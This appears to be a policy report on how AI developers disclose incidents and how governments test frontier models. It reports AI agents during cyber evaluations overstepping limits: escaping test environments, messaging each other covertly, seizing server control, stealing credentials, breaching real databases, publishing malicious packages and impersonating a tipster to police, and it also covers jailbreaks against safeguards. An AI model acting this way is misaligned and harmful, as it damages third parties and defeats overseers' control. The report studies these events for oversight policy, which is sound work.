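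The next day OpenAI got in touch, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. According to OpenAI's technical report, the connection emerged after an alert on 19 July led its staff to files that the agents had stored outside the company. The files included Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that its intruder had taken the same ones. Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers during its own investigation. OpenAI could hardly have kept its role quiet for long, so its speed here is weak evidence of what it would do if nobody else were investigating.

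The technical report is more revealing about the weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs:

- Around 26 May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages on a shared server and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.
- On 27 June responders traced suspicious network scanning to a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
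- On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server, which supplied software packages. They took it offline and added restrictions, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

At the time, the managers responsible for incident response did not know about the message system or understand its importance. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The signals were near misses of the kind the Frontier Model Forum would leave to voluntary sharing. Even a company that trusts the recipient cannot share a warning that its own managers have not understood.

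On 6 July, a day after finding that the server was compromised, OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of the server's software, about the flaw that the agents had used. OpenAI took 29 days to send Australia a comparable notice about its own model's conduct.

### Anthropic's two disclosures

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to examine its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its search on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest was from April. In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

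In the most serious case, a model took credentials from a real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of its data. Another model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after finding the incidents, although by 30 July it was still trying to reach one of them. The two it reached had not noticed anything. The post does not mention notifying a government.

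In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. By September, it was calling the models' actions misaligned, though within a narrow scope. When its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, even as it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could build on the analysis. An early report gives officials and the public valuable facts, but a company's first interpretation of its own accident deserves less weight.

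Notification took longer in the Philadelphia case. A Claude model posed as someone who knew about an unsolved killing and submitted a tip through a police website. Police dated the submission to 18 July. The tip went to a spam folder (Wilson, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, 2026). Anthropic notified the department 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Fortune reported that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

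Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described several kinds of misconduct, such as submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around restrictions on data that required a fee or a token. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic had notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police told the public themselves that they were one of the agencies.

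Anthropic considered the effects minimal, and that seems right for Philadelphia, but only because a spam filter caught the tip. If detectives had read it in July, they could have spent weeks on it or questioned an innocent person before Anthropic warned them.

### What publication set in motion

Public disclosures helped companies identify incidents and victims, as supporters of confidential disclosure expect private reports to do. Hugging Face's post gave OpenAI an incident to compare with its own evidence. OpenAI's announcement then led Anthropic to identify three victims, at least two of whom did not know anything had happened. OpenAI also discovered the Medicare breach through a review that followed the Hugging Face case.

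Officials could have started the same searches by passing a confidential warning to every developer, but only if they had been told first and were willing to alert a company's competitors. In October the federal government was still planning its system for receiving such warnings.

The official reaction to Anthropic's October report is harder to credit to publication. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) says the disclosure prompted a White House directive to AI companies to secure their systems. But Anthropic had also briefed the White House privately, so officials might have issued the directive without the public report.

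The cases in the table are also a biased sample, because all of them became public. If a company promptly told officials about an accident and nobody published it, outsiders could not count it as a success for confidential disclosure. Companies have used confidential disclosure well for other kinds of news. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos Preview before announcing it, and AI companies told the American government about weaknesses in encryption that was still in use.

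Those briefings were about a model's power or a flaw in somebody else's work, while the slow notices were about a company's own mistakes, which it could fear would bring embarrassment and legal liability. Confidentiality reduces the embarrassment but does little about liability when the recipient is the victim, as Services Australia was. A handful of cases cannot establish a rule, but these don't support the idea that a private channel alone is enough to make companies report their failures promptly.

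### How pilots report their mistakes

The best-known evidence that confidentiality encourages candour comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

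The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had an obvious reason not to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA arranged for NASA, which has no power to punish them, to receive the reports instead. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976 and works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew describes an unsafe event or situation. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip.
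2. At least two analysts with aviation experience read the report, and they may phone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA returns the strip with a date stamp, as proof of filing, and keeps no record of the name.
4. Analysts remove other identifying details and add many of the reports to a public database. If a hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

The FAA also gives limited immunity to people who report incidents. Someone who broke a regulation can avoid a fine or suspension by filing a report within ten days, provided that the violation was inadvertent, did not reveal a lack of competence, and did not follow another proven violation in the past five years. The FAA may still record the violation. It may not use the report as evidence, but it can act on evidence from elsewhere if the reporter does not qualify for the waiver. Narrow legal protection for AI companies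 could work in much the same way.

The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. Airlines must report accidents immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them and publishes its findings.

People have filed more than two million confidential aviation safety reports since 1976, and recently about 100,000 a year. This is strong evidence that professionals will admit errors under these conditions, but it doesn't show how much confidentiality matters on its own, because filing a report can also spare them a penalty. Pilots also have a personal stake in safety, which a company's lawyers may not share when they review an incident report.

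NASA warns users that the database has biases. Reports are voluntary and mostly unverified, and airline pilots file a large share of them. A pilot who suspects that a controller noticed a mistake has more reason to file than one who thinks nobody did. The number of reports on a hazard therefore cannot show how often it occurs, and a rise may only mean that more people have heard about it. Researchers can use the database to learn what kinds of things go wrong, but not to compare the safety of two airlines.

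### What AI reporting has in common with the ASRS

| Feature | Aviation Safety Reporting System | AI incident reporting in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individual staff | Mainly the company; California also protects some employees who report dangers |
| Recipient | NASA, which cannot punish | California's emergency office, which does not bring cases itself; in New York and the EU, bodies that also regulate |
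| Removal of names | Before publication | In the combined annual figures that California and New York plan |
| Limited immunity | For prompt reports of inadvertent violations | None comparable under the three laws |
| Public database | Individual accounts, searchable online | None under the three laws; companies publish some cases themselves |

AI incident reporting has adopted the confidentiality of the aviation system but not most of its other features. NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), publishes reporters' accounts without identifying them. Laws on AI incidents generally keep the accounts secret too, and the public learns only the total number of incidents. The ASRS is therefore better evidence for publishing reports anonymously than for disclosing incidents only to governments.

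AI incident reports would be harder to anonymize than aviation reports. Many airlines fly the same aircraft on similar routes, so NASA can leave in enough detail for a report to be useful. With so few frontier AI developers, the same detail might identify the company. A neutral body could wait until several companies had reported similar events and publish them together, though the delay would make the warning less useful.

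Reports from individuals might help more. An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet in May, but the managers in charge of incidents apparently did not understand this in July. Under an ASRS-like system, any member of that team could have sent an account to outside specialists, who might have recognised its importance or matched it with a report from another developer. California's whistleblower protection does not quite fill this gap, because it covers serious dangers and violations, and an employee may not think an odd message on a server qualifies.

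Companies could not use the aviation example to justify keeping the Medicare or Hugging Face breaches secret. In both, a model had already entered someone else's systems, which makes them more like accidents than near misses. In aviation, the confidentiality and the waiver do not cover accidents.

### The American notification protocol

The White House began work on its own reporting system in October. In the week after Anthropic's report, the leaders of its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence and a vice chair of the task force, is to build the system for AI developers. It is meant to give the government early warning of problems including breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (methods for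 getting past a model's safeguards).

Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. That period ends on 12 February 2027. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that the first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. At that stage, the reporting system was a task assigned to one official, and companies' cooperation depended on the voluntary accord they had signed in September.

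Whether a company's notice counts as on time will depend largely on when the protocol's reporting period begins. If it begins once the company has finished investigating, OpenAI's notice to Australia might count as on time. New York's 72-hour limit avoids this problem because it applies whether or not the company has reached its own conclusion.

The longest delays came before the companies knew that anything was wrong, so even a strict reporting deadline would not have shortened them. Anthropic found its three incidents within a day of starting to look, but at least one had gone unnoticed since the spring. Requiring companies to search their records of tests and internal use regularly might therefore uncover more incidents than a shorter reporting deadline would.

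The protocol also needs to require developers to notify the affected organisation directly, through a contact who reads such messages at once, and to tell the federal government at the same time. A report to Washington would not have alerted Services Australia that it needed to close the hole in its portal, or the Philadelphia police that they should disregard a tip.

Another difficulty is that Michael works for the Pentagon, which is not a neutral recipient like NASA. Anthropic has reason to worry about how officials there might use an admission of failure, given its dispute with the department over military uses of its models. CAISI would be closer to NASA's role because it cannot fine developers, but its staff make informal reports to a White House office, so it would be less independent than NASA is from the FAA.

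## Whether governments can use what they are told

Even a prompt and frank report helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went to the agency that owned the broken portal, which still needed five days to confirm the flaw. A report about a dangerous AI model usually goes to an office that cannot fix the model or order anyone else to fix it.

### From receipt to repair

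A confidential report has to get through seven steps before it protects anyone:

1. An official with the right clearance and some technical knowledge receives the report and reads it in time.
2. The agency stores it securely.
3. Specialists check the company's claims, ideally by testing the model themselves.
4. Somebody judges how serious the finding is, and whether it calls for a warning, a delay or nothing at all.
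5. The office passes the finding to a body with authority over the problem.
6. That body acts, for example by ordering agencies to protect their networks or asking the developer to postpone a release.
7. Testers come back later to see whether the action worked.

In the case of Mythos Preview, the American government had trouble with the fifth step. Anthropic had briefed senior officials on the danger, including some from CISA, which defends the country's critical infrastructure. But IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that CISA still did not have access to the model weeks after its release, so the agency could not use it to look for security flaws in the systems it protects. The White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting.

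CISA may also find it harder to act on future warnings. GovExec's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026) reports that the president's budget would cut the agency's funding by about $707 million, while MeriTalk found a cut of around $360 million in the budget's appendix. Congress may not approve either cut.

### Staff, money and powers

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts the centre's funds at about $15 million, including a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a limited version that would run basic tests.

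The administration has asked for close to the lower figure. NIST's budget request for 2027 proposes $27 million for CAISI and 34 new posts, including five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. Part of the money would pay for work on chemical and biological threats, but none of the job titles is for a biologist, so the centre would presumably borrow that expertise from other departments. NIST, its parent body, is shrinking at the same time. It had lost about 420 employees by May 2025, and *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the House's proposal for 2027 would cut its laboratory funding from $844 million to $725 million.

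Members of both parties want CAISI to have more resources. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously in June for a bill to establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, said that was not enough. He proposed $100 million and removing the bill's cap on the number of technical experts, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures.

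Money alone may not solve the problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same committee in July that the people who can test these models could easily earn more in the private sector. The senior technical posts in NIST's request pay about $169,000.

Britain spends much more. The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to a minister's answer to parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested.

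The same article states that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained, while the institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both can be true if companies share some of their methods and withhold others. A tester who knows nothing about a model's training will find it harder to tell whether the developer removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model to hide it.

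The British institute also has no legal power over developers. When a member of parliament asked in July 2025 whether it would get any, the minister replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). In June 2026 the government said that the institute has early access because developers respect it (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). A developer that stopped respecting it, or came under pressure from another government, could refuse access. In October the British government announced plans for changes to the law and a new incident response (Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

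The NSA has resources that no civilian tester can match, including professional hackers and knowledge of what foreign intelligence services are trying to do. It keeps its budget and staff numbers secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many people it has assigned to AI models. The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations, which suggests that the agencies must take staff from other work.

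Only the European Union gives one recipient of disclosures the power both to demand information and to act on it. Since August 2026 the European Commission, working through the AI Office, has been able to require documents from a developer, test a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict or recall a model. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to launch a model. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but they also promote European AI and help apply the rest of the AI Act.

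California's SB 53 tells the Office of Emergency Services to receive and review incident reports, but does not let it test a model or halt a release. Only the attorney general can seek penalties. Linford (2026), in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*, reports that the attorney general's November lawsuit against OpenAI covers 80 incidents in which the company allegedly lost control of its models. Four days after the suit was filed, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, reported Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

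| Recipient | Resources | Power to demand information | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $15 million in 2026 | None; relies on agreements | None |
| NSA | Secret | None under the order | None under the order |
| UK AISI | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | None | None |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | Yes | Yes, through the Commission |
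| California's Office of Emergency Services | A general disaster agency, with no testing team under SB 53 | Only the reports the law requires | None |

The government bodies with the most experience testing AI have the least authority. When the American government restricted Anthropic's models in June, it had to use the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, which has the legal power but does not specialise in testing AI.

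### Who runs the American testers

CAISI has had three heads in 2026. In April the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, and, according to Axios, pushed him out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that an official described Fall's appointment as interim from the start, and that the department expected to name a replacement within weeks. In early November the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, was still filling in.

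Officials also disagree about what the centre is for. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in June that some thought the executive order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had by then invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre with him. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The same month, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government.

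There is a reasonable case for the move. A tester who works near the decision-makers can warn them within an hour, and ABC News reports that some people expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. But this closeness also exposes the centre's findings to political pressure. Companies also need to know whom to contact when they want to report a problem, and that contact has changed several times this year.

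### What a 30-day review allows

Executive Order 14409 gives officials up to 30 days with a covered model. A rough estimate of what CAISI could do in that time can start from its budget, using these assumptions:

- Each employee costs about $454,000 a year. This is IFP's figure of $350,000 for a technical employee, plus its allowances of 10% for other overheads and then 10% for contractors and 8% for computing.
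- Six employees in seven are technical, which is at the low end of IFP's range.
- Half of the technical staff can leave other work to review a model.
- Thirty days contain four working weeks. Staff spend one setting up and correcting the tests and one writing the report, which leaves ten working days for testing.

On these assumptions, $15 million pays for 33 people, of whom 28 are technical and 14 are available. Those 14 can do 140 person-days of testing. The table repeats the calculation for other budgets, and for UK AISI it starts from 100 technical staff.

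| | Technical staff | Person-days of testing, one model | Person-days each, three models at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026, $15 million | 28 | 140 | 47 |
| CAISI with the 2027 request, $27 million | 51 | 255 | 85 |
| CAISI as IFP would fund it, $84 million | 158 | 790 | 263 |
| UK AISI | 100 | 500 | 167 |

A staff of this size can run a standard test properly. The 2024 test of o1 involved 400 attempts at hacking challenges. If a specialist spent 20 minutes reading the record of each attempt, the full set would take about 17 of the 140 person-days. But the 140 person-days also have to cover biological and chemical weapons, the model's safeguards and its behaviour when unsupervised. With three models under review, as could easily have happened in June, each subject would get about 12 person-days per model.

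The New York Times reports that UK AISI's attack team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. A month is therefore long enough to find a serious hole, but probably too short to show that none are left. If testers use the whole month on the first round, there is also no time for the seventh step, because the developer still has to make a repair and the testers have to attack it again.

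Computing power is a further limit. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a July briefing in which UK AISI warned that cheaper tests can make a model look less capable of hacking than it is. If CAISI divided its present budget in IFP's proportions, it would have about $1 million a year for computing. A model that fails a hacking test run on so small a budget might pass with a larger one.

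The estimate leaves out the NSA and the other agencies in the federal review, and they may contribute far more people than CAISI does. It also assumes that half of CAISI's specialists can drop their current work, which is generous because CAISI also writes standards and studies Chinese models.

### Findings that led to repairs

The best evidence that governments can use private information comes from their tests of safeguards. In September 2025 Anthropic described how CAISI and UK AISI had tested early versions of the filters that stop its Claude models from helping with weapons, before the company put them into use. One of their attacks disguised harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them. Anthropic redesigned the system instead of just blocking that attack. OpenAI similarly repaired ChatGPT Agent within one business day, although that product was already on sale when CAISI attacked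 it.

Small teams without legal powers achieved these results, which is a serious objection to the view that recipients need the power to compel. They had better access than any outsider, and the companies wanted to know what the teams had found. Xander Davies, who leads the British attack team, told The New York Times that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us".

His description also shows that the company controls the last two steps. It decides what to repair, and the institute learns about the repair from the company unless it gets another chance to test. The known successes concern filters and software, which a developer can strengthen without giving up a product. A developer would lose much more by acting on a finding that a model is too dangerous to sell, and there is no public example of a testing institute persuading a company to cancel a release on those grounds.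 Anthropic did strengthen Fable 5 after officials raised concerns in June, but by then an export-control order had taken the model offline.

### Whether governments keep secrets safe

In January 2024 hackers broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system run by CISA. Chemical plants had used it to tell the government which dangerous substances they held, where they were vulnerable and how they protected themselves. The hackers got in through remote-access equipment made by Ivanti. CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect the same equipment days earlier.

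CISA had encrypted the data and found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but it could not rule out that they had seen some of the data. It notified the affected companies and individuals in June, about five months later. The law behind the programme had expired in July 2023, so the government still held a list of the country's most dangerous chemical sites after losing the authority to inspect them. A rule to delete reports after a fixed period would reduce this kind of risk for AI companies too.

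In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses CAISI. No theft of an AI developer's confidential test results from a government is publicly known, though officials might keep such a theft secret. AI models themselves have increased the risk. For example, an OpenAI agent took non-public data from an Australian government portal.

Companies are hardly safe from theft either. How much a report adds to the danger depends on what the government holds. Government testers who use a model through the developer's servers never have the weights, so a thief who breaks into their office cannot take them. A list of working attacks on several companies' safeguards is more dangerous in a government office than at any one company, because a single theft would expose all the attacks.

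Classification protects such a list by restricting it to separate networks and people with security clearances. It also slows the fifth step, because hospitals, water companies and volunteers who maintain open-source software usually lack clearances, so officials must write an unclassified version before warning them.

### Who oversees the recipients

If a government office ignores or loses a warning, the company that sent it may be the only outsider who knows. Others can find out only through legislatures, auditors, inspectors general or public-records requests, and classification weakens all of these.

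| Who checks | What they can normally see | What classification changes |
|---|---|---|
| Committees of Congress | Testimony, documents and budgets | Members can get secret briefings but can't normally repeat what they hear |
| The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress | Most agency records | Staff with clearances can read the files, but the public may get only a summary |
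| Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies | Their own agency's records | They keep their access but must leave secrets out of public reports |
| People who request records | Anything that no exemption covers | Agencies can refuse, and judges usually defer to them |

Legislators have struggled to oversee even the unclassified work. Two months after Senator Budd's letter, Congress was still asking about the halt to CAISI's reports, although the halt was not complete, since NIST lists a later assessment of a Chinese open-weight model. In Britain, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked in July to meet UK AISI, and wrote in September that its request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. If the committee cannot arrange a meeting, it is unlikely to find out whether the institute followed up a particular finding.

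Inspectors general are better placed because they work inside the agency and can read classified files, but they are also easier to remove. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate those who sued.

The executive order that has governed US classification since 2009 forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. But someone who suspects they have done so usually cannot see the document to prove it. Few overseers could judge a model's test results without help, so they would need their own technical staff or would have to rely on the testers they are supposed to check.

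Some of the information Congress needs is not secret. In its budget request, NIST measures CAISI's performance by the number of test reports the centre publishes, with a target of eight for 2027 if Congress grants the requested increase and four if it does not. Congress cannot learn from that number whether anyone repaired a weakness. The centre could also publish how many warnings it received, how many it checked within a month and how many repairs it confirmed by retesting, without naming companies or describing flaws.

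## Which governments get early access to new models

UK AISI has tested frontier models since 2023, but in September 2026 it did not have access to Anthropic's newest one. The institute has no legal right to test any model and gets models mainly from American companies, so those companies or the US government can end its access. Most other governments have no such access.

### Access before September 2026

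The United States is in the strongest position to get early access. CAISI has agreements with five developers, all of which are American companies or belong to one, and Executive Order 14409 provides for up to 30 days of access to a covered model.

Developers give Britain early access voluntarily, and that access has gone well beyond hacking tests. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute pre-release copies of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, which the institute used to test whether the models would sabotage AI safety research while helping with it.

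The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sometimes tests versions of models that have fewer safeguards than the ones customers get. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

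Some governments cooperate with the British testers. In May 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and its Australian counterpart agreed to work together on evaluation methods and share research findings, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety. This cooperation can spread what the testers have learned, but a developer's confidentiality terms may still prevent them from sharing the model and the detailed results with partners.

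Australia, Canada, Japan and Singapore, but not India, were also founding members of an international network of AI safety institutes that first met in November 2024. The network's first joint test used Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download, so the members did not need the developer's permission.

### The request to let American agencies test first

Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to the British institute. The decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier AI in future. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, it was the first major model that a developer had kept from the institute before launch. British officials worried that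 American developers were turning protectionist, and Anthropic had not explained its decision.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

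*White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Saskia Koopman, City AM, 2026) reports two American justifications. One is the wish to secure American systems first. The other, from a senior official, is simply "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Neither company openly disputed the request. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it had said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to expand access to more partners, including international ones, "as quickly as possible". OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, acknowledged that it had not received Mythos 5.1 but said it still had "strong relationships" with all frontier developers. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6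 Astra before release.

The Astra test is consistent with the official's account if American agencies had tested the model first. Britain can still lose its chance to test before release if it goes second. If American agencies use their full 30 days and British testers then need four weeks, the developer must either postpone the launch by four weeks or release the model before the British have finished. A company with close competitors will be tempted to release it. Both governments could avoid the delay by testing at the same time. Testing one after the other would also interrupt collaborations like the one in 2025, when UK AISI and OpenAI spent months finding and repairing weaknesses together.

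For two weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic or the White House had decided to withhold Mythos 5.1. The White House's request was apparently informal, but Anthropic had good reason to comply because the government had used an export-control order to restrict its models in June. When a government makes such requests in private, the public may blame the company for the government's decision, or the other way round.

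The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the decision followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The decision covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind is based in London, so if this account is right, British officials had needed the US administration's approval to test models from a company based in Britain.

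The White House and the companies did not immediately respond to questions about the reversal. The reports also leave open whether British testers may now work alongside American agencies or still have to wait for them.

British access did continue. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a UK AISI report dated 2 December, draws on pre-deployment tests of frontier models. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from the same month, describes tests on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. By the end of November, therefore, Anthropic was again sharing its strongest models with Britain before release.

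### Europe's wait for Mythos

The European Union took much longer to get access to a Mythos model. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, obtained Mythos 5 in September after five months of talks. The talks must therefore have started around April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The American export order of 12 June interrupted these efforts. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the order cut off ENISA, while some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the preview version. Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) shows that the first relaxation of the order, at the end of June, did not help Europe.

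But the order explains only part of the delay, because it lasted 18 days and ENISA waited another ten weeks after the Commerce Department lifted it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA got access three months after selected partners did. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) confirms that the agency was testing the model by 10 September. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5.1. ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a week earlier, so not every developer's models took as long to reach it.

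ENISA had to negotiate because the AI Act gives the European Commission, not ENISA, powers over these models. The Commission couldn't use those powers until August, when the talks were nearly over. They may have strengthened Europe's position in the last few weeks of the talks, but there is no public evidence that they persuaded Anthropic. National governments in the EU have less power over these models than the Commission, which supervises the models on behalf of all member states.

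European officials also receive information late under the law. The Model Report is not due until a model reaches the EU market, and the earlier notice about computing power mainly establishes that the model is covered. Neither duty gives officials a month to test a finished model before launch. A developer that offers a model only to American organisations can argue that it has not put the model on the EU market and so owes no report. The EU has much stronger legal powers over developers than Britain, yet UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 and published a report on the incident by early August, a month before ENISA's access became public.

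### What decides who gets access

| Recipient | Earliest access | Basis | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies | Before release, and up to 30 days before trusted partners | Jurisdiction over the companies; voluntary agreements | A company's refusal |
| UK AISI | Before release, including unfinished versions | Testing skill; voluntary agreements | A developer's decision or pressure from Washington |
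| ENISA | For Mythos 5, three months after selected partners | Negotiation | A developer's decision or an American export order |
| EU AI Office | Full report by the model's EU release | Law | The developer keeping the model out of the EU |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Findings shared by UK AISI | Agreement between the institutes | Confidentiality terms on British tests |

A government's early access to new models depends most on whether it has jurisdiction over the developer. In 2026 the American government delayed or cut off other countries' access to American models, and no other government could do the same to the United States. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, citing CNBC, reports that developers now need the American government's approval for their lists of early-access partners. A power company or hospital network outside the United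 States may therefore need permission from Washington as well as from the developer for early access.

Skill at testing models helps a government get early access because the developer gets something in return. UK AISI finds weaknesses that companies want to fix, which is probably why they kept working with it even though it could not compel them to. A new institute with a handful of staff has less to offer and would have to ask for access as a favour.

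Close security ties did not protect Britain from the request in September, though they may have helped to reverse it. The reversal came within three weeks of Politico's report, while the EU negotiated for five months. The comparison is imperfect because Britain wanted to resume an existing arrangement and the EU wanted a new one. The EU's advantage is its large market, which developers are reluctant to stay out of and which lets it impose duties on those that enter. Smaller countries have neither close security ties nor a large market, and depend mainly on what larger governments or companies choose to tell them.

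### The argument for limiting access to a few governments

Any government that holds a list of unfixed software flaws or working attacks can leak it or use it. An intelligence agency with early access to a strong hacking model could attack other countries' networks before anyone has fixed the flaws in them, and the developer would be unlikely to find out. A developer therefore has good reason to choose carefully which governments it trusts and to prefer defensive agencies such as ENISA.

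More testers also mean more chances of an accident. UK AISI is one of the world's most experienced institutes, and nine runs in its test still went wrong. A less experienced team might make a worse mistake with the safeguards off, or take longer to notice it. The American official did not mention this incident as a reason for the request, but it supports requiring testers to meet security standards before they receive such a model.

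Theft of the model itself is a weaker reason to exclude a government, because its testers often don't have the weights. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, developers would reduce the risk of theft more by securing their own computers than by excluding British testers.

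Washington understandably wants to secure its own systems first, but governments and companies around the world run much of the same software. British testers who find and report a flaw can therefore help protect American networks too. Making allies wait also leaves their hospitals and power companies less time to prepare for a model that may soon be on general sale.

Exclusion also works only while other developers are behind. According to The Next Web, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out the same day as the news about partner lists and matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks called this "concerning" and warned that other countries would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down. One benchmark is not enough to establish that Kimi K3 is as good at hacking as Mythos 5. But a country without early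 access to American models may soon face comparable capabilities from elsewhere, with less practice in testing for them.

### Warning the countries at risk

People in countries without early access face the same dangers as people in countries with it. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal, although Australia had no say in how the company tested its models. The export order cut off access to Mythos for ENISA, an agency that helps protect 27 countries, while two American companies kept theirs. That result is hard to defend on security grounds alone.

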